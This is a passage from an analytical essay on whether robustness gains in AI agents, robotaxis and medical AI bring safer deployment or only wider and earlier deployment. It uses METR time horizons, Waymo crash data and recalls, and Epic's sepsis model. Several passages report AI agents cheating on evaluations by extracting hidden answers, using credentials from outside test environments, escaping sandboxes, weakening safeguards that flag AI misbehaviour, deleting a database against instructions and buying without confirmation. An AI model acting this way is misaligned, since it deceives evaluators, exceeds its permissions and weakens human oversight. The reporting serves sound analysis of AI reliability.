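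The newest models were generally slightly more robust to rewording, and robustness on GAIA was one of the few scores that clearly improved over time. Some progress in robustness has therefore reached users, at least for everyday variation, though the study did not test deliberate attacks. The overall score barely reflects such gains because each robustness metric makes up only a ninth of it. If a model's wording score rose from 0.8 to 1, its overall score would rise by about 0.02. The nearly flat trend in overall scores is therefore weak evidence about robustness research in particular.

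### Three explanations for a nearly flat line

Developers may be holding reliability at a fixed standard and using any progress to launch sooner. The three companies' models had similar scores, which is consistent with a shared standard but also with shared methods that have shared weaknesses. A fixed standard for each quality doesn't easily explain why calibration and rule-breaking improved while consistency stayed flat. Developers also couldn't have held this particular score constant on purpose, because Rabanser and colleagues had only just devised it.

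Developers may instead ignore reliability when they decide to launch. In the threshold model, reliability would then have no weight and a pass-through of 100%, so any progress on it would appear in the scores of released models. Flat scores would mean that there was little progress, or that changes made to increase ability had cancelled it out. The lower consistency of larger models could be an example of such a cancellation.

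The third explanation is that there was little progress to pass on. Rabanser and colleagues lean towards this when they suggest that calibration and safety improved because developers trained for them. This explanation fits the pattern best, since the qualities that developers probably worked on did improve, and those improvements reached users. But nobody has published what each company tried to improve, so this is an inference from the results.

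Tests of unreleased versions could distinguish the three.

| Explanation | Unreleased versions before launch | Effect of a new robustness method |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard | Reliability rises to the usual level, and the company then launches | Earlier launch, same reliability |
| Developers ignore reliability | Reliability has no relation to the launch date | Same launch date, higher reliability |
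| Little progress | Reliability barely changes, even in the best internal models | Nothing to observe until a method works |

The test would require dated scores for several versions of each model on the same tasks, and a record of what was delaying its launch. Outside evaluators already get some early access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, recorded observations of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. Those observations concerned the model's ability to do AI research, but evaluators could use the same access to measure reliability.

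Rabanser and colleagues also expect better measurement to speed up AI development, because developers need to know where agents fail to build better ones. They warn that companies could use good scores to justify deploying too early. They want more work on reliability, but both of these concerns are versions of Critch's worry.

### Task length at a given success rate

A longer series of measurements comes from METR, which introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, based on more than a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task around eight times, and a logistic curve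 then relates success to the logarithm of the human time. That curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length. If the odds of success were inversely proportional to task length, an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, its 80% horizon would be about 73 minutes and its 99% horizon about 3 minutes. A model that can sometimes complete tasks of several hours may therefore be reliable only on very short ones.

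Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour, and each of the next three releases doubles it. With *k* = 1, success on a one-hour task rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. An owner who keeps assigning one-hour tasks sees the failure rate fall from 50% to 11%, but if the owner doubles the task length with each release, half the tasks still fail. A rising horizon alone therefore doesn't indicate whether users are getting greater reliability or just longer tasks.

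The 80% horizon doesn't solve this problem because, for a given *k*, it is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two grow together. If the 80% horizon grew faster, models would be getting more reliable relative to their general ability. Comparing the two growth rates resembles measuring effective robustness, which also separates an extra gain from the gain expected from general progress.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling time of four months for METR's original time horizon plot. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) describes METR's November update, in which some abilities continued to grow exponentially but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of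 the designs useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

The horizons have also become harder to measure as models solve most of the tasks. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates stayed within the earlier margins of error. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had affected earlier models less.

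Cheating also makes the results harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. A developer who mistook cheating for success would overestimate how reliable the model is for users and might release it too soon.

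A model's conduct can also improve sharply between releases. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Claude Mythos 5. METR judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1, another recent Claude model, on tasks with checkable answers, so better conduct did not require less ability.

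### Agents in use at OpenAI

A model's reliability in a product can differ from its score. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that safety depends largely on where and how people deploy a model. The essay is mainly about misuse and makes a weaker claim about accidents. But its point also applies to agents, since teams limit what an agent may do and have people check its work.

The reliability of the agents that OpenAI's researchers use varies widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the researchers' work with coding agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

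| Task | Period | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to October | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August to October | 25% |
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |

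Researchers gave agents tasks that they failed to finish alone three times out of four. That can be sensible when failures are easy to catch. Suppose an agent saves *V* hours if it succeeds, and trying it takes *c* hours of instructions and checking. If people miss a share *m* of its failures, and each missed failure costs *H* hours, the agent is worth using when

*pV* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *mH*

where *p* is its success rate. With three hours to save, 15 minutes of effort and no missed failures, a success rate above 8% is enough. If people miss a tenth of failures and each one costs 60 hours, the agent has to succeed 69% of the time. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost of running the agent.)

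So no single reliability threshold applies to all uses, though each use may have its own. The threshold also depends on how well people can detect failures. If better detection halved the share of failures they missed, the required success rate would fall from 69% to 54%. An agent that only just met this lower standard would fail more often, but the people who depend on its work would face undetected failures in 2.3% of tasks instead of 3.1%.

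Success rates rose from March to October, which suggests that researchers did not offset all the progress by assigning harder tasks. OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate improvements in ability, because researchers may have changed what they gave to agents. They may have chosen easier tasks within each band, or harder ones that hid some of the progress.

### Published incidents

Some agents have failed badly after release. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They argue that their metrics could have exposed such weaknesses before release. But they matched the metrics to known failures and did not use them to test the products involved.

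Fortune reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. On 20 October, OpenAI published another report, which described two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from 19 cases without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if they performed a million tasks, and about one in 5.3 million if they performed 100 million. Nor can a rising number of cases show that agents are becoming less reliable, because if cases doubled while use grew tenfold, the rate would have fallen by 80%. A more basic problem, according to Rabanser and colleagues, is that agents have no agreed definition of failure and no fixed range of tasks over which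 to measure it.

A complete count of failures, multiplied by the average harm per failure, would give an estimate of total harm. But published cases include only failures that a company has detected and chosen to disclose, so better monitoring can raise the number even as agents improve. In a lawsuit that EconoTimes reported in November, California alleges at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments.

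## Driverless cars and medical AI in use

The public records on driverless cars are better than those on AI agents. Companies that run automated cars in the United States have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Anyone can use these two sources to calculate Waymo's crash rate and check whether it changed when the company moved into harder conditions.

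### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo (2023) counted two collisions in its first million driverless miles of the kind that drivers would typically report to the police. Later studies compare its crash rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports Kusano and colleagues' result at 7.1 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports a result at 56.7 million. The other figures in the table are Waymo's own.

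| Driverless miles | Crashes with any injury | Crashes with an airbag deployed | Crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% fewer | – | – |
| 56.7 million | – | – | 85% fewer |
| 71.1 million | – | 71% fewer | – |
| 170.7 million (to December 2025) | 82% fewer | 83% fewer | 92% fewer |
| 220.6 million (to March 2026) | 82% fewer | 82% fewer | 94% fewer |
| 270 million (to June 2026) | 82% fewer | – | 95% fewer |

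Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, which have more safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

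Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach police records. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in March 2026 would be about 73%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates in the other two columns, and its own totals include crashes that other drivers caused.

Each row also includes all the miles in the rows above it, which hides recent changes. Waymo's cars had 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. By 220.6 million miles they had 66, so the rate over the miles in between was 0.21 per million. If Waymo counted crashes the same way both times, that fall is too large to be chance. But the cumulative reduction relative to human drivers slipped from 83% to 82% in early 2026, so by that measure the cars did slightly worse in those months than their earlier average.

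It is much less certain that Waymo's rate of serious crashes has improved over time. Its cars had three serious crashes over 220.6 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 50. The 85% reduction at 56.7 million miles implies that about two of the three happened by then. If the rate had never changed, there would still be about a one in six chance of at least two of the three crashes happening in that first quarter of the miles.

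### More cities, freeways and weather

In November 2025, Waymo offered driverless rides in five cities, according to CBS News. A year later it operated in 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), or 15 by other counts.

| Date | Change in where Waymo's cars drive |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Freeway rides begin in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles; California approves a larger area in the north of the state |
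| February 2026 | Dallas and Houston open to people on a waiting list |
| April 2026 | New restrictions where flooding is likely |
| May to June 2026 | Freeway driving stops, then resumes from 25 June |
| July 2026 | Waymo prepares to drive without a human specialist in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa |
| August 2026 | Dallas and Houston open to everyone |
| November 2026 | Freeway driving stops again, in every market |

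The gains therefore brought both fewer crashes and wider operating conditions. The service's advantage over human drivers in crashes with any injury has hardly changed since the 7.1-million-mile mark, while the service has spread to many more streets. Crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag have become rarer.

But the published rates mostly leave out the new conditions. Waymo's latest update covers only Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, none of which gets much snow. It also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. An 82% reduction on familiar surface streets is therefore weak evidence of safety on freeways or in a Denver winter.

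Results also differ among the five cities. The cars had 0.57 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.91 in Los Angeles, so the same software would have a 60% higher crash rate if all its driving moved from Phoenix to Los Angeles. As with the tumour classifier, the average can get worse because the mix of conditions changes.

In Atlanta, one of the newer cities, Waymo's cars had about five injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 35 over the same distance. This is good evidence that the system still worked in a new city. The evidence on serious crashes is thin. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), Waymo had none, and human drivers would have had about 1.2. An average driver would have had about a 30% chance of having none.

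### Waymo's criteria for readiness

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company judged whether a system was ready. Waymo estimated how often human drivers have crashes of each severity in particular operating conditions, and compared its system's collision rate with those estimates. It considered drivers at their worst too low a standard on their own, so it also looked for a benchmark that reflects how a safe driver behaves.

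Waymo now describes its overall goal as the absence of unreasonable risk. It groups possible hazards and sets acceptance criteria. Each new version must then pass tests of the vehicle's design, its driving and the way the company operates it. Waymo also writes and separately reviews a safety case, which is a formal argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to drive without a human.

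Waymo compares its system with a simulated driver who is sober and always watching the danger. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

These criteria resemble the version of the threshold model with separate minimums. They also set a standard for particular conditions, so better handling of heavy rain can allow cars to operate in it without making them any safer in sunshine. Under such a rule, it is normal to use a robustness gain to operate in more conditions. Waymo's published crash rates are so much lower than the average driver's that either the standard is stricter than parity with that driver or Waymo's cars exceed it by a wide margin.

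### When earlier deployment prevents crashes

The formula for total harm leaves out the mistakes of the human drivers that driverless cars replace. Up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers. Waymo prevented 707 injury crashes if every mile its cars drove replaced a mile driven by a human, but added about 156 if none did.

Injury crashes fall as long as at least 18% of driverless miles replace human driving. Cheap robotaxis could generate a lot of new trips and empty journeys between passengers, but probably not enough to push that share below 18%.

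Waymo estimates that its cars, driving about 4 million miles a week, prevent one serious-injury crash every eight days. If a robustness method brought a fleet of that size into use six months earlier, at the same reliability, it would prevent about 23 such crashes. Under Critch's assumption of a fixed reliability bar, the research would then be beneficial, because the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. Waymo cites simulations by the research organisation RAND in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more injuries than waiting years for much safer ones.

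The argument works only in conditions where the cars are safer. It can't yet be made for deaths separately, because Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. It also doesn't apply to Critch's main concern, human extinction, because no existing activity causes extinction at a known rate that AI could reduce.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's handling of freeway roadworks is a clear example of a safety fix leading to renewed deployment. Waymo opened freeways to some riders on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). The following spring, its cars started entering lanes closed for roadworks.

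NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, describes six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April. In each, a car drove past ramp-closure signs and into a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its procedures for closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

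Waymo gave two causes, which may have acted together. The system sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Only the first is a failure of recognition, since a car can detect the cones and still drive between them if its software treats something else as more dangerous. Freeway roadworks were within the system's operating conditions, so it failed in an uncommon situation that it was approved to handle.

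Waymo stopped freeway driving, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. It began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving nine days later.

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the problem came back, with eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles.

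The June fix improved robustness, and it allowed Waymo to resume freeway service, which then had 11 failures of the same kind in 40 days. None of these would have happened if Waymo had stayed off freeways, so this is a small-scale example of Critch's worry. The software may still have been better than before. There were at least 13 such failures in the spring, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they became rarer per mile without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways in each period. If Waymo's tests overstated the improvement, the company also resumed the service sooner than the real improvement justified.

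California's response resembles the kind of demand Shah described. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Robustness research would help Waymo return to the freeways sooner, but the cars would have to meet the stricter standard the DMV has set. Paoletto (2026) notes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV acted because earlier corrections hadn't stopped the incursions.

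### Flood water and school buses

Another recall shows the limits of detecting unfamiliar conditions. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The detector had worked, but the car lacked a safe response to flooding on that kind of road.

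Waymo changed its operating rules the same day. While it worked on a permanent fix, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. These limits reduced the number of uses in dangerous conditions, which is one term in the formula for total harm, but did not change how well the software handled floods.

School buses have been harder to deal with. American drivers must stop for a bus that is letting children on or off. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) described cars that stopped correctly but drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report also mentions features Waymo had designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which suggests that one reasonable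 rule may have interfered with another.

Waymo updated the software of 3,067 vehicles. In January 2026, its cars in Austin were again involved in incidents with school buses, which the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining. By November, NHTSA was asking whether the fix had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations under review happened after the company said it had installed the fix.

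These failures barely show up in the crash rates. A car can illegally pass a school bus many times before it hits a child, so a low injury rate can hide a serious weakness. Similarly, a car that enters a closed lane may injure no one, but it could kill a worker if one is on foot there.

### Cruise and Tesla

Safety records vary between robotaxi companies. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, operated in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared about one million driverless Waymo miles there with about three-quarters of a million from Cruise. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, and Cruise had significantly more.

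On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over is a sensible response to most minor collisions, but it was dangerous here because the pedestrian was under the car. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

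Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. This let Tesla release software that still made mistakes a driver had to correct. In February 2023, it recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could, for example, go straight from a turn-only lane. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. When Tesla began robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat.

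Waymo and Cruise deployed at different levels of reliability in the same city and under the same regulator, so the industry had no single reliability standard for deployment. Tesla chose to deploy its software with a human supervisor, and people tend to watch less closely as a system improves. Better robustness could have affected each company differently. Cruise was already carrying passengers with a poor crash record, so better software would have protected people immediately. At Tesla, enough progress would allow the company to remove the supervisor.

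### The missing comparison

None of these records includes a fleet built without robustness research. Waymo has changed its sensors, maps, training data, software and remote assistance, and any of these changes may have prevented crashes. It also combines the results of all its software versions, because dividing the miles by version would make the statistics weaker. The fall in airbag crashes therefore can't be credited to any one kind of research.

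Companies also largely choose what to publish. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reviewed 736 public-road crashes involving automated driving. It judged that 89 of those involving Waymo and 50 of those involving Cruise were serious enough to report to the police. But it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. A company has more reason to publish its mileage if its record is good.

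Pooling data across companies doesn't solve the problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used the mileage reported to California from 2020 to 2024 and found 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles. The rate fell slightly over time, but the trend was not statistically significant. The paper takes the difference between this trend and the trend in the raw count as a sign that growing use, rather than growing risk, drives the number of incidents. That may be right, but the raw count was also nearly flat.

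### A sepsis warning at a new hospital

Epic, which makes software for patient records, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did well on Epic's own data and much worse in a hospital that used it. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals used it.

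*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the alert level the researchers examined, it raised an alarm in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or two-thirds. About seven in eight alarms were false.

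Clinicians had also noticed many of the cases that the model caught. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases. A hospital that bought the model for its AUC would have learned very little about this number, which matters most to patients.

Some of the drop came from a difference in what the tests measured. Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before sepsis began. When they included scores from up to three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to about 0.80, close to Epic's own figures. But a warning is of little use once a doctor has recognised the illness. So the model met the threshold partly on an easier task than the one hospitals needed, as well as on different patients.

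Epic's model had not gone through review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, so each hospital had to decide whether it was good enough. In 2022, Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Outside testing probably contributed to this change. Local training helps the model handle differences between hospitals, but it can't fix a poor choice of what to predict or when to predict it.

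### Approval and recalls of medical devices

FDA review doesn't guarantee that a device has been tested at many hospitals. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2020. Makers had evaluated 126 of them only on previously collected data. For 93, the public documents didn't report an evaluation at more than one site. Some makers may have tested at several sites without publishing the results, but hospitals can't rely on unpublished tests.

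Most medical AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that test data represent the patients and places a device is intended for, but guidance isn't binding. American rules also don't generally require a new test at every hospital that buys a device.

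Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve planned updates to medical devices in advance, which can include adapting a model to a particular site. The data rules in the European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to consider the geographical setting where the systems are intended to be used, though these rules don't yet apply to medical devices.

If approval tests don't cover new hospitals, a method that improves performance only at new hospitals won't speed up approval. Patients there would get the full benefit if makers adopted the method, but makers would have little reason to do so. Requiring tests at new hospitals would give makers a reason, but robustness research could then speed up approval.

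Recalls give some idea of how medical AI devices perform after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) had a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls, but the study can't show that testing would have prevented them. It also doesn't separate failures on unfamiliar data from ordinary software faults.

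A missed diagnosis is harder to notice than a car in a closed lane. Waymo owns its whole fleet and has sensor recordings of what happened, and it restricted driving on the day of the flood. The maker of a diagnostic device may never learn that the device missed a patient's disease. A low number of recalls is therefore weaker evidence of safety in medicine than for robotaxis.

### Accidents in which no component fails

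Researchers in systems safety have a more basic objection to judging AI by its reliability. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including its staff, procedures and incentives, while robustness is a property of one component. Robustness is necessary, but accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified.

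One medical model selected patients for extra care by predicting their future health costs, which were used to represent how ill they were. In the United States, health providers spend less on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated the needs of Black patients. If researchers had made its cost predictions equally accurate at every hospital in the country, the model would have been robust by the usual definition but would still have underestimated those needs at every hospital.

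Kroll and colleagues also describe how business pressure affects the use of evidence. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence of safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A better component would have helped, and so would a regulator that rejected evidence from another aircraft.

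Several of Waymo's problems fit this description. Claims Journal reports that a car that obeyed a police officer's signals had a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. On the flooded road, the car detected the flooding correctly but responded badly. Waymo's remedies included maps, weather rules and remote staff as well as better software. Similarly, the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed got much of their agents' reliability from workflows and permissions.

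The objection applies most strongly to claims based on a benchmark score or a diagnostic model's AUC. It applies less to Waymo's crash rates, which are measured on public roads and so already include the effects of maps, remote staff, other drivers and pedestrians. Those rates can still fail to reflect the risk of a rare disaster, especially one that affects many cars at once. The objection also doesn't show that component research is wasted, because a car that can't recognise a closed lane needs better recognition whatever else its owner changes.
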